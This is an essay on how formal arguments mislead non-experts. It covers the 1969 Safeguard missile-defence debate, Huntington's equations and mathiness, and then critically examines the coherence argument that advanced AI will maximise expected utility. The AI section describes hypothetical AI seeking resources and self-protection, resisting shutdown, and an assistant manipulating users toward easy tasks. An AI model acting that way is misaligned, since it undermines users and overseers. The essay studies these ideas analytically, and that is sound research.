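Nixon won the critical Senate vote in August 1969 by 51 to 50. Wohlstetter then prompted the Operations Research Society of America to appoint a committee to investigate the experts' conduct. Operations research, which developed during the Second World War, uses mathematics to improve how organisations work. The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. The committee set out guidelines for analysts in about ten pages and judged the testimony in a much longer appendix.

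The committee found that Rathjens had made some small errors, and it judged some of his assumptions biased. It also found that Jerome Wiesner, another opponent, had claimed without justification to be using the Pentagon's official figure for the chance of destroying a silo, and that Wiesner, Rathjens and the physicist Steven Weinberg had charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman. The committee could find these faults because the witnesses had given specific numbers. Nobody could have shown that Rathjens had misread a graph if he had said only that "a good many" missiles would survive.

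Five of the twelve members of the society's council objected to publishing a judgement on individuals. The committee had announced no rules in advance, and one of the six people found at fault, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, heard of the investigation only when he received the report. Doty pointed out that Wohlstetter belonged to the society and none of the six did. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that astronomers had every right to criticise Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of the solar system although he never claimed to be an astronomer. Edie was right that expertise does not depend on membership, but Doty observed that most of the disputed points, such as the reading of a graph, did not require expertise in operations research.

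A more serious objection was that the committee had checked the wrong calculation. The Senate was deciding whether to buy Safeguard, so it needed to know whether the system would save enough missiles to be worth the money. Opponents had concentrated on this question and supporters on the danger to the silos. The committee examined almost nothing but the danger. Douglas Brooks, a member of the society, accused it of the cardinal sin of operations research, choosing the wrong framework. Near the end of the appendix, the committee conceded that the debate had not settled how much protection Minuteman needed, given the bombers and submarines that would also survive.

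Simple arithmetic shows why the opponents cared more about this question. Suppose every warhead destroys one silo, the country needs 200 of its 1,000 missiles to survive, and Safeguard can shoot down 100 warheads. If the attacker has fewer than 800 warheads, enough missiles survive without any defence. If the attacker has more than 900, too few survive even with it. Safeguard makes a difference only between those two numbers, and the attacker could cross that range by adding 34 SS-9s with three warheads each. Doty thought the forecast of 500 SS-9s happened to make the best possible case for Safeguard. Garwin compared the system to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber who has to descend 300 feet. Hoeber and McGarvey answered that the threat was not fixed like the height of a cliff, and that the United States could enlarge the defence as the threat grew. That is a fair reply, but it makes the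 case for Safeguard depend on which side could expand more cheaply.

The committee also recommended that, in such debates, supporters of a weapon should show that it is desirable in some reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents should show that it is undesirable in all of them. Garwin read this several times and could not make sense of it. Car insurance pays off in some futures, he wrote, but whether to buy it depends on the price and on how likely those futures are. If a defence costs 10 and is worth 100 in one of twenty equally likely futures and nothing in the others, it passes the committee's test, although its expected benefit is only 5. Almost any weapon would pass, even though the rule's logical wording makes it sound neutral.

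Doty noticed a similar difference in how the committee treated individual witnesses. It accepted retargeting as an assumption because Wohlstetter had not claimed that anyone could do it yet, and spent nine pages suggesting how it might work. Panofsky had doubted that Soviet submarines could pin the Minutemen in their silos by exploding warheads overhead, and the committee told him he should have considered every reasonable tactic and shown that none would succeed.

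### Who believed the report

Among the people Doty knew who understood the subject well, all but one of the supporters of Safeguard approved of the report, and all the opponents criticised it. Several senior science advisers who had taken no public position thought it biased. But several people who had long experience of policy in other fields and no special knowledge of missile defence read it carefully and concluded that it made a strong case against the scientists it criticised. This was Doty's impression, and he sympathised with the critics. Still, it resembles Eriksson's result, in that the readers who could not judge whether the calculation mattered were the ones who gave it credit.

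Senators could redo Rathjens's arithmetic, but they had to take the word of the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, for what experts had concluded in private. Foster told the public that a confidential report by a group of scientists, the O'Neill committee, had found the equipment fit for its purpose. According to *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, one of those scientists protested that Foster was crediting them with recommendations they had never made. Garwin added that Foster had told a Senate committee he discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. In fact, he brought it to them three days after Nixon's announcement.

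Experts can also leave out a risk because their discipline has no way to calculate it. In *Arguments that count*, Slayton (2013) compared how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defence over six decades. She uses the term "disciplinary repertoires" for the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to frame a new problem. Science advisers knew in the 1950s that a missile defence would rely on very fast computers. They had no accepted way to analyse how software might fail, so they analysed radars and missiles, for which physics gave them equations. In Slayton's account, computer scientists could speak with authority about a catastrophic software failure only decades later, after computing was established as a science. Doty's list of what an analysis of Safeguard should cover included the radars, nuclear effects and keeping the system ready, but not software.

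The Army declared the only completed site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. Arms control and politics had changed so much by then that the closure does not show whose estimate of the surviving missiles was better. According to *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective on the affair, the debate was the first in which the technical arguments over such a weapon had a full public hearing. Congress's own auditors at the GAO later cited the society's guidelines in urging analysts to tell decision makers about their assumptions and uncertainties.

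### Three equations without units

Wohlstetter and Rathjens at least agreed on what they were counting. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington set out three equations whose terms had no agreed measure:

social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

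political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation is the process by which people leave traditional ways of life, move to cities, learn to read and begin to want more. If the economy does not satisfy their wants, they become frustrated. If they also have little chance of rising in society, they turn to politics, and if parties and public institutions are too weak to absorb them, the country becomes unstable.

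The mathematician Neal Koblitz attacked the equations in an essay on how people use mathematics to intimidate, *Mathematics as Propaganda* (Koblitz, 1981). He asked what units the quantities had and whether the reader was allowed to do algebra with them. If so, the three equations combine into one:

social mobilisation = economic development × mobility opportunities × political institutionalisation × political instability

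Koblitz thought this absurd. It looks less absurd when rearranged to give instability, which then rises with mobilisation and falls with the other three, as Huntington believed. But the equation also implies that halving economic development and doubling institutionalisation would leave instability exactly the same, and Huntington had no measurements that could support so exact a claim.

Dividing one score by another makes sense only if the scores do more than rank the countries. Suppose that country X scores 40 for mobilisation and 20 for development, and country Y scores 60 and 40. Frustration, which is mobilisation divided by development, is then 2 in X and 1.5 in Y. If a statistician changes the development scale so that Y scores 25 instead of 40, Y is still the more developed country, but its frustration rises to 2.4, which is higher than X's. As in the example of the walker's umbrella,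 the result depends on the spacing between the numbers, and here nobody had explained what determined the spacing.

Huntington replied that the equations were shorthand for relationships among things that nobody could fully quantify. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of artificial intelligence, defended him. In *Unclad emperors*, Simon (1988) argued that much everyday reasoning about magnitudes relies only on their order, and that students should learn the rules for it. On this reading, the first equation means that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with development. The other two work similarly, so we can validly infer, without any units, that instability rises if mobilisation rises and nothing else changes except as a result.

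But under the ordinal reading, we can't predict whether frustration will rise or fall when mobilisation and development rise together, as they do in most modernising countries, the subject of Huntington's book. To predict frustration there, he had to say that mobilisation was growing faster than development, which requires measuring both on a common scale. The same claim in ordinary English would require that scale too, but far fewer readers would have thought to ask for it, so in this respect the equations helped Huntington's critics.

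The argument turned bitter. Koblitz wrote in 1988 that "mathematical verbiage is being used like a witch doctor's incantation", a line quoted in EconoSpeak's *Economists As Bullying Witch Doctors* (2008). According to a summary of the exchange on the same blog, Simon disagreed with Koblitz and two other mathematicians, Steven Weintraub and Saunders Mac Lane, about continuity and reasoning from order. The mathematicians asked him, "Why not use plain English that everyone can understand?" Simon answered that there was little point in debating someone so insensitive to the laws of logic.

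### The vote at the National Academy of Sciences

The National Academy of Sciences is an honorary society that also advises the US government through the National Research Council. Its members refused to elect Huntington in 1986 and again in 1987. Serge Lang, a Yale mathematician and a member since 1985, led the opposition and sent the other members a thick file of documents. Huntington had done well in the postal ballot of all members, but a third of those at the annual meeting could block any candidate, according to the newsletter of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA, 1987). Barron's *NAS Rejects Huntington For Second Straight Year* reports that about 530 members attended in 1987, so about 177 votes would have been enough to block him.

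Lang argued that Huntington made political opinions look like science. In The Harvard Crimson's *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS*, he quoted a 1968 article in which Huntington suggested that the United States in Vietnam might have stumbled on the answer to guerrilla wars by driving peasants into the cities. Huntington had based the article largely on a report for the State Department, and Lang could not get a copy from him or the government. Lang's demand to see the report was reasonable whatever one thinks of the equations, because scientists are expected to show the data or proof behind the results they announce.

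Huntington did cite some measurements. Lang mentioned a correlation of 0.50 on the same page as the equations. A correlation of that size leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Koblitz (2014) recalled in *Mathematics and Narratives, Take Two* that Huntington had also cited a study that gave apartheid South Africa a high "satisfaction index", partly because of its number of telephones per person, which included the many telephones owned by white South Africans. A social scientist could have objected to this index without knowing any algebra.

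Huntington's defenders said that the mathematicians were judging a field they did not understand. Eleven social scientists in the Academy circulated a letter calling his use of mathematics useful and appropriate. The council of the American Political Science Association, which Huntington led as president in 1987, declared that much of the opposition rested on "distressingly uninformed knowledge of his scholarship". But Lang quoted a critic from within the field, the Michigan political scientist David Singer, who thought Huntington had neither the knowledge nor the interest to do scientific research.

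The economist Paul Samuelson gave COSSA a better argument. He pointed out that Oliver Heaviside greatly advanced electrical engineering with demonstrations that pure mathematicians found lacking in rigour. Lord Kelvin, a far better physicist than Darwin, deduced that the Earth was too young for evolution to have taken place as Darwin supposed, but physicists who know about radioactivity now reject that deduction. Kelvin had started from a false premise about what was inside the Earth. Samuelson concluded that each discipline should set its own standards, though he allowed that an occasional raid by outsiders might serve as "a careful audit".

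The vote did not settle whether the equations meant anything. Lang's campaign also raised Huntington's support for the Vietnam War and his research money from the CIA, and some natural scientists doubted political science as a whole. COSSA judged it impossible to say how much each of these affected the outcome. Being good at finding other people's errors also does not make someone a reliable judge. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's "Serge R. Lang *51", Lang argued in the mid-1990s that the scientific evidence that HIV causes AIDS was faulty. He was wrong, and an official who trusted him because of the Huntington affair would have been badly misled.

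### Loose links between words and symbols

In 2015 the economist Paul Romer called a fault of this kind "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. Like real mathematical theory, mathiness mixes words and symbols, but it leaves room for slippage between them, and between theoretical claims and claims about the world. Romer contrasted it with Robert Solow's 1956 model of growth, in which "capital" is a variable in the equations and also means machines and buildings that a statistician can count. He complained that a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott called an input to production "location" without equations that would give the word its usual meaning. Romer was not neutral, since several of the economists he criticized defended a theory of competition that he had opposed for years.

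People had made the complaint before the name existed. Time's *Science or Sorcery?* reports that the sociologist Stanislav Andreski mocked the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss for representing a fight between two animals as "jaguar = anteater (−1)". Taken literally, the equation means that a jaguar equals one divided by an anteater.

Koblitz also discussed an equation that was more clearly defined but misleading in another way. The biologist Paul Ehrlich held up a card on the *Tonight Show* that read D = N × I, where D is damage to the environment, N is the number of people and I is the impact of each. He took it to show that nobody could control pollution without controlling population. If I is the average damage per person, the equation is true by definition, so it also holds for a country where population grows by 10%, damage per person halves and total damage falls by 45%. Koblitz imagined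 a viewer asking whether I was the same for the president of a chemical company as for everyone else, but thought most viewers would be too intimidated to ask.

### When written assumptions help

Defenders of formalism reply that writing an argument in symbols exposes assumptions that prose hides. An exercise Koblitz gave his students supports this view. He took a world population of 4 billion, growing at 2% a year, and projected it a century ahead in three ways.

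| Assumption | Population y after t years, in billions | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% a year | y = 4e^(0.02t) | 29.6 |
| Growth slows as the population rises | y = 8 / (1 + e^(−0.04t)) | 7.9 |
| The growth rate itself shrinks by 2% a year | y = 4e^(1 − e^(−0.02t)) | 9.5 |

Koblitz's lesson was that population is too complicated for a simple model. But the exercise also shows that equations can help people trace a disagreement to its source. If three demographers described these futures in words, they might all sound sensible, and a listener would hardly guess that one expected nearly four times as many people as another. With the equations, she can see which assumption makes the difference and look for evidence about it.

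The defence is weaker when there are many assumptions. Koblitz quoted the historian Thomas Haskell on *Time on the Cross*, a 1974 book in which Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used statistics to argue that American slavery had been efficient and less harsh than people thought. Haskell observed that quantitative historians must state their assumptions, but that nothing limits how many they make or how many they build on one another. The book reported an average of 0.7 whippings per slave per year on one plantation. Haskell found that this figure was too low and that even an accurate average would answer the wrong question, because whipping was meant to frighten everyone who saw it. The slaves there had to watch a whipping about once every four and a half days.

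Even an obvious fault can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. In 1955 the British psychologist Cyril Burt reported a correlation of 0.771 between the intelligence scores of identical twins raised apart, based on 21 pairs. In 1966, with 53 pairs, he again reported 0.771. Real data would almost never agree so closely. Anyone could have compared the two figures, but the psychologist Leon Kamin did so only in the 1970s, after others had used Burt's work to argue that inequality was largely genetic.

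Huntington's equations had been in print for well over a decade before Lang took them to the Academy. Koblitz describes a friend who criticised them in a seminar on historical method and pointed out the absurdities that follow from taking them seriously. The professors and other students objected, and some had trouble following the algebra. Defenders of formalism say that a reader can find the flaw in a formal argument, and she did, but she lacked the standing to make anyone listen. By the time Lang, who had that standing, used it, the equations had become part of a quarrel about Vietnam and the social sciences.

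In Commentary's *Sociology Learns the Language of Mathematics*, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan compared the ordinary reader of formulas to a medieval layman listening to a priest's Latin, and added that mathematics, unlike Latin, cannot be replaced by a vernacular. That may be true of proofs, but the most important questions in these two disputes were easy to put in English: what are the units, and how many more missiles would it take to overwhelm the defence? Checking every line of a proof by computer would not have raised either question.

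Romer feared that if mathematical papers disappointed readers too often, readers would decide that telling real theory from mathiness wasn't worth the effort, and authors would then have little reason to do the harder work of producing real theory. A senator would have been unable to make that distinction from the start, because she could never have spent a month examining Wohlstetter's assumptions.

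Doty suggested helping her by having each congressional committee hire a small, balanced group of respected technical consultants for a two-year Congress. They would stay out of the public debate, help choose the witnesses, question them at the hearings and demand written answers to any unsettled questions. In 1969 such a group could have asked Wohlstetter and Rathjens to repeat their calculations using each other's assumptions, and then to do the same with 600 SS-9s and Safeguard in place. Both men already had the figures, so this would have taken them an afternoon, and the senators would have had the results before they voted.

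## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximise utility

A theorem that writers on AI risk often cite concerns preferences, which are harder to inspect than the warheads Wohlstetter and Rathjens argued about. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published it with their theory of games. It states that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Since about 2007, some researchers have used the theorem in a coherence argument, which is mostly not mathematical. They argue that an agent that breaks the axioms is open to sure losses, that a capable AI would not accept sure losses, and that it will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser.

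### How the theorem turns preferences into numbers

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives the four axioms in their usual form.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Cannot rank a career in law against one in music, even after the law firm adds $100 to its offer |
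| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | Refuses any risk of death, however small, to gain a dollar |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, a 50% chance of X is better than a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% is the same | Reverses its choice when both options become less likely by the same factor |

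If an agent satisfies all four, there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L is at least as good as M if and only if sum of L(outcome) × u(outcome) ≥ sum of M(outcome) × u(outcome)

The converse also holds, so no utility function of this kind can represent an agent that breaks even one axiom.

The proof derives utilities from the agent's own choices. In the example of the walker with the umbrella, we can give the best outcome (dry, with free hands) a utility of 1 and the worst (a soaking) a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good to the walker as carrying the umbrella. If that gamble has a 50% chance of the best outcome, the umbrella has a utility of 0.5. By independence, we can replace the umbrella with that gamble wherever it appears in a larger lottery. A lottery with a 30% chance of the best outcome, a 40% chance of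 the umbrella and a 30% chance of a soaking is then as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility. The walker prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

Utility in this sense summarises an agent's preferences. The agent does not need to calculate anything, and the theorem does not involve trades, losses or intelligence.

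### Paying to go in a circle

The connection with losses comes from a separate argument, the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and $10. It pays $1 for B, another for A and a third to get C back, so it ends with C and $7. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Decision theorists call the agent's strategy dominated, because keeping C and the $10 would have left it $3 richer and no worse off in any other way.

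But this agent does not look ahead. Suppose it knows in advance that it will get only these three offers. It can foresee that it would accept the last one, so swapping B for A would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it refuses the second offer and keeps B, which it was willing to pay a dollar for. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to catch agents that look ahead, so foresight alone does not settle whether cyclic preferences are safe. But each of those pumps also needs assumptions about how the agent chooses.

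*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) uses the Allais paradox to give a money-pump argument for the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference means that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

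Yudkowsky describes a game that collects money from someone with both preferences. A switch starts at A, the certain million, and a coin is to be tossed. The player gets whatever the switch is set to if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, setting A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and setting B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the original choice, prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. A player who thinks ahead could leave the switch alone, or move it and resolve not to touch it again. Whether an agent should keep such a resolution also matters for completeness.

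### From money pumps to a forecast about AI

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) traced the forecast to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In his better-known "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro claimed that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing. From this he argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek resources and protect themselves, an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

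Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same argument in a talk at Stanford University in 2016. According to the transcript in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he went through examples like the ones above and concluded that sufficiently advanced agents "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". He said this justified discussing future AI in terms of utility functions instead of the learning methods engineers were using. He then imagined a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot never stops pouring, because more water always slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full.

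In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky compared the results to many spotlights "all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He acknowledged in a footnote that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, and that its examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics, as the real argument, but said he did not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. *Coherence theorems*, on Arbital, the explanatory site for which he wrote the essay, moves from the example of a traveller who wastes money on taxis to the suggestion that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem".

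With the missing premises written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody could lead any agent that breaks one of the axioms into a sure loss.
2. Developers, competitors or the AI itself will remove every such weakness from a capable AI.
3. The AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, so we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
4. Its utilities will depend on the state of the world, as with the cauldron, so the representation tells us roughly what it will do.

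Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the axioms imply the representation in step 3. The first two steps and the last are claims about agents, markets and machines.

### An agent that cannot rank its options

Thornley checked the theorems cited for step 1 and reported that none of them establishes it. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem start from axioms about preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does, and neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but only those that come from inconsistent degrees of belief. Someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails 70% will pay $1.30 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays $1. The example shows that this person's beliefs need correcting, but not that the person must be able to rank law against music. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences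 are complete and transitive.

Completeness is easy to overlook because an agent offered two things has to do something. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. That person has a preferential gap, and so has incomplete preferences.

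The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. If it starts with A, its preferences allow it to swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept A.

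Thornley's answer is that the agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent gives up A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses A−, which is worse than A, and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it did not prefer A− to B. Thornley proved that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would do later. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the philosopher Steve Petersen has since formalised a choice rule of this kind.

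Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability excludes Thornley's rule. It holds that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still ahead, so an agent holding the album should treat A− the same way whether or not it once held the egg. Some philosophers find this obvious, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that Thornley's and Petersen's arguments strongly challenged it. The dispute has limited bearing on the forecast about AI, because Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, while step 2 is about what engineers will build. An AI agent that keeps a record of its earlier choices can follow Thornley's rule even if doing so is irrational.

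An agent that has turned down A always keeps B when offered A−, but it might take A− if it had never been offered A, so its choice doesn't show that it simply prefers B to A−. We could describe it as having one complete set of preferences only by counting "the album after giving up the egg" and "the album" as different outcomes. That makes a utility function much easier to fit and, as the argument about whole histories shows, much less informative.

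In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic offered a small money-pump theorem. Suppose an agent can state, for every pair of situations, how much it would pay to move from one to the other, with a negative figure if it would want to be paid. If it would pay $2 to move from A to B and $1 to move from B to C, it must demand payment to return to A, or the round trip will cost it at least $3. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but observed that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, since it requires a figure for every pair.

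The need to plan ahead is a better argument for complete preferences than the risk of being exploited by traders. Suppose an agent cares about a project's speed and its safety but has no rate of exchange between them, so it prefers one plan to another only if the plan is better on both. It will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One adds 3 to speed and takes 1 from safety, and the other does the reverse. Once an offer arrives, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it. But when it plans in advance, it can see that accepting whichever offer comes gives an average gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in both speed and safety, while refusing gives zero. It should therefore commit to accepting, as an agent that weighted speed and safety equally would also accept.

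More generally, if an agent can choose between plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats on both averages maximises some weighted sum of the two. An agent that plans well will therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser within a single problem, but it need not use the same weights in the next one. Any weighting between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 would have led to the same plan here, and the agent can leave the exact weights undecided until a further choice depends on them. This argument supports a weaker conclusion than step 3, but it does not depend on anyone trying to cheat the agent.

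Completeness also matters for the design of safe systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that earns reward in every context, with its user deciding which task comes next. If an easy request earns 1 and a hard one 0.2, the assistant gains by persuading the user to make easy requests. Following Thornley's work on shutdown, they propose that such a system should have no preference between histories in which the user sets different tasks. It would still do each task as well as it could, but would have no steady motive to influence which task it got. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale. If coherence arguments were sound, though, a capable system would lose these gaps in its preferences, so there would be little point in trying.

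### What it costs to avoid every loss

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales concludes that the argument for modelling advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser fails, partly because immunity to money pumps would bring little benefit and might have substantial drawbacks.

Company boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Alice and Carol). The board has the kind of cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits, yet companies run this way survive in highly competitive markets. Bales inferred that either pumps are rare in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses from them. Real swindlers usually lie or know more than their victims, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either.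 An AI company with a fixed budget might do better to teach its system to detect fraud than to remove the last cycle from the system's preferences.

For continuity, Bales did not even find an argument that breaking the axiom leads to a sure loss. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or smaller still. The agent gets something for its penny each time, although its behaviour looks foolish to many people.

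Maximising utility can also require an impractical amount of computation. An agent facing 50 yes-or-no decisions can take them one at a time if they do not affect one another's value. But if the value of each depends on all the others, there are 2^50 combinations, about a thousand trillion, and ten more decisions would multiply that by about a thousand. Shortcuts exist for some of these problems. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make choices that both maximise utility and obey the axioms. An agent with such a utility function has to approximate, or obey the axioms while giving up on its original goals.

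Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argued that a machine much cleverer than we are will look coherent to us because we will not be able to see its lapses. That is plausible for such a machine, but it replaces "no sure losses" with "no sure losses that a human could spot", and rival AI systems might spot more. Bales ended with a similar compromise, in which the pressure to avoid exploitation moves AI systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet.

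### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose that steps 1 to 3 are true after all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that we would have learned almost nothing about what an AI will do. Let h* be the complete history of whatever the agent actually does, and define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 for every other history

The agent maximises this function perfectly. A robot that twitches at random, a rock, and the agent that paid $3 to go in a circle each maximise a function of the same kind. For the agent that went in a circle, we can assign the highest utility to holding C, then B, then A, then C again while paying each time. The money pump showed a mistake only because we assumed that the agent cared about its final holdings and its money. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of an airline that boasts of having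 money-pumped a passenger who paid for several flights and ended up at home, although the passenger isn't worried because they wanted a holiday.

If utilities can attach to whole histories, every agent is an expected-utility maximiser, so the forecast rules out no behaviour. Restricting utilities to states of the world gives the forecast content, but an agent that cares about something else can then break the axioms without making any mistake by its own standards. The cauldron robot is alarming because its utility depends on a single fact about the world at the end. Yudkowsky chose that utility function, and the axioms give no reason to prefer it to one that also assigns value to stopping when told.

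*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour but argues that it still creates some pressure towards pursuing goals. That seems right for a system that already has goals about the world and pursues them clumsily, since it can get more of what it wants by becoming more consistent. AI Impacts also notes that an entity without preferences of that kind would not be under this pressure. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect advanced AI to have goals about the world.

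A system's behaviour when its circumstances change can show how strongly it pursues a goal. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It pursued 20 degrees only as long as nobody changed the wiring. A system that kept the room at 20 degrees through many such changes would be pursuing that temperature in a much stronger sense, and we could predict what it would do after the next change.

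Levine also reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents of that stronger kind. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under each of a range of changes to its environment, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. For example, an agent choosing between two treatments will switch from one to the other when the probability of a hidden condition passes some threshold, and the observer can infer from that threshold how effective the agent thinks each treatment is. The theorem has more content than a coherence argument because it assumes more. It also takes the utility function as given, and Levine adds that behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

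### Whether training and competition select for coherence

Levine gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, and states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the classic example. The theorem does not explain why an agent would satisfy its axioms, and Levine gives two further reasons. One is that competition may remove agents that traders can exploit. The other is that companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which builds an objective into training through a numerical reward.

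The argument from competition has mixed support. Company boards are a counterexample. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economists who found that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences break the axioms, because sellers bidding for the same customer can make little profit by exploiting that customer. Other work they cite found that such preferences can be stable under evolution.

Training is a stronger reason to expect advanced AI to maximise utility. A reward function gives every result a number, so the ranking it produces is complete and transitive. But a trained system doesn't necessarily adopt the reward as its goal. Levine mentions experiments in which agents learned to pursue something else that had coincided with the reward during training, and thinks an important missing piece is a theory that could predict an AI's goals from its training.

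Human feedback may also push systems towards completeness, for a reason unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and do not let them say that the two are incomparable, so the systems learn from people whose preferences appear complete. The paper treats this as a flaw, and its recommendation that developers drop the completeness axiom assumes that they have a choice.

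Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models have more coherent values. This is the best evidence for the forecast so far, because it concerns real systems and the trend is in the predicted direction. However, a test that makes a model choose between two outcomes every time cannot distinguish a gap in its preferences from indifference, so such results are better evidence about whether preferences are cyclic than about whether they are complete. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out separate tests of language models against each of the four axioms, which treats their coherence as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

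*Revealed Rationality* proposes to check models' answers against the axioms and to penalise inconsistency. If developers adopt this, their models will become more coherent because the developers chose to make them so. The paper also warns that a coherent model can be badly wrong. A forecaster who every day gives a 70% chance of rain in the Sahara and a 30% chance of no rain is consistent.

### What citing the theorems changed

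Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read about a theorem to see whether it changed how likely they thought advanced AI was to maximise utility. Indirect evidence suggests that the citations changed what many readers believed mathematicians had proved. Thornley collected passages from more than a decade of papers and posts that present the link between avoiding losses and maximising expected utility as an established theorem. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticises Omohundro for hidden assumptions and for offering no real evidence for one of them, says the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem demonstrates that anyone who does not maximise expected utility is exploitable. This omits the theorem's conditions, as in Pfleiderer's "Q shows that X".

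The belief also affected which problems researchers worked on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that many treated AI alignment as the problem of aligning an expected-utility maximiser, because they thought advanced systems would inevitably be one. Not all the formal work depended on this belief. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a MIRI report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), assumes von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences "for simplicity" in a footnote, and adds that the problems it studies would arise however one encoded preferences.

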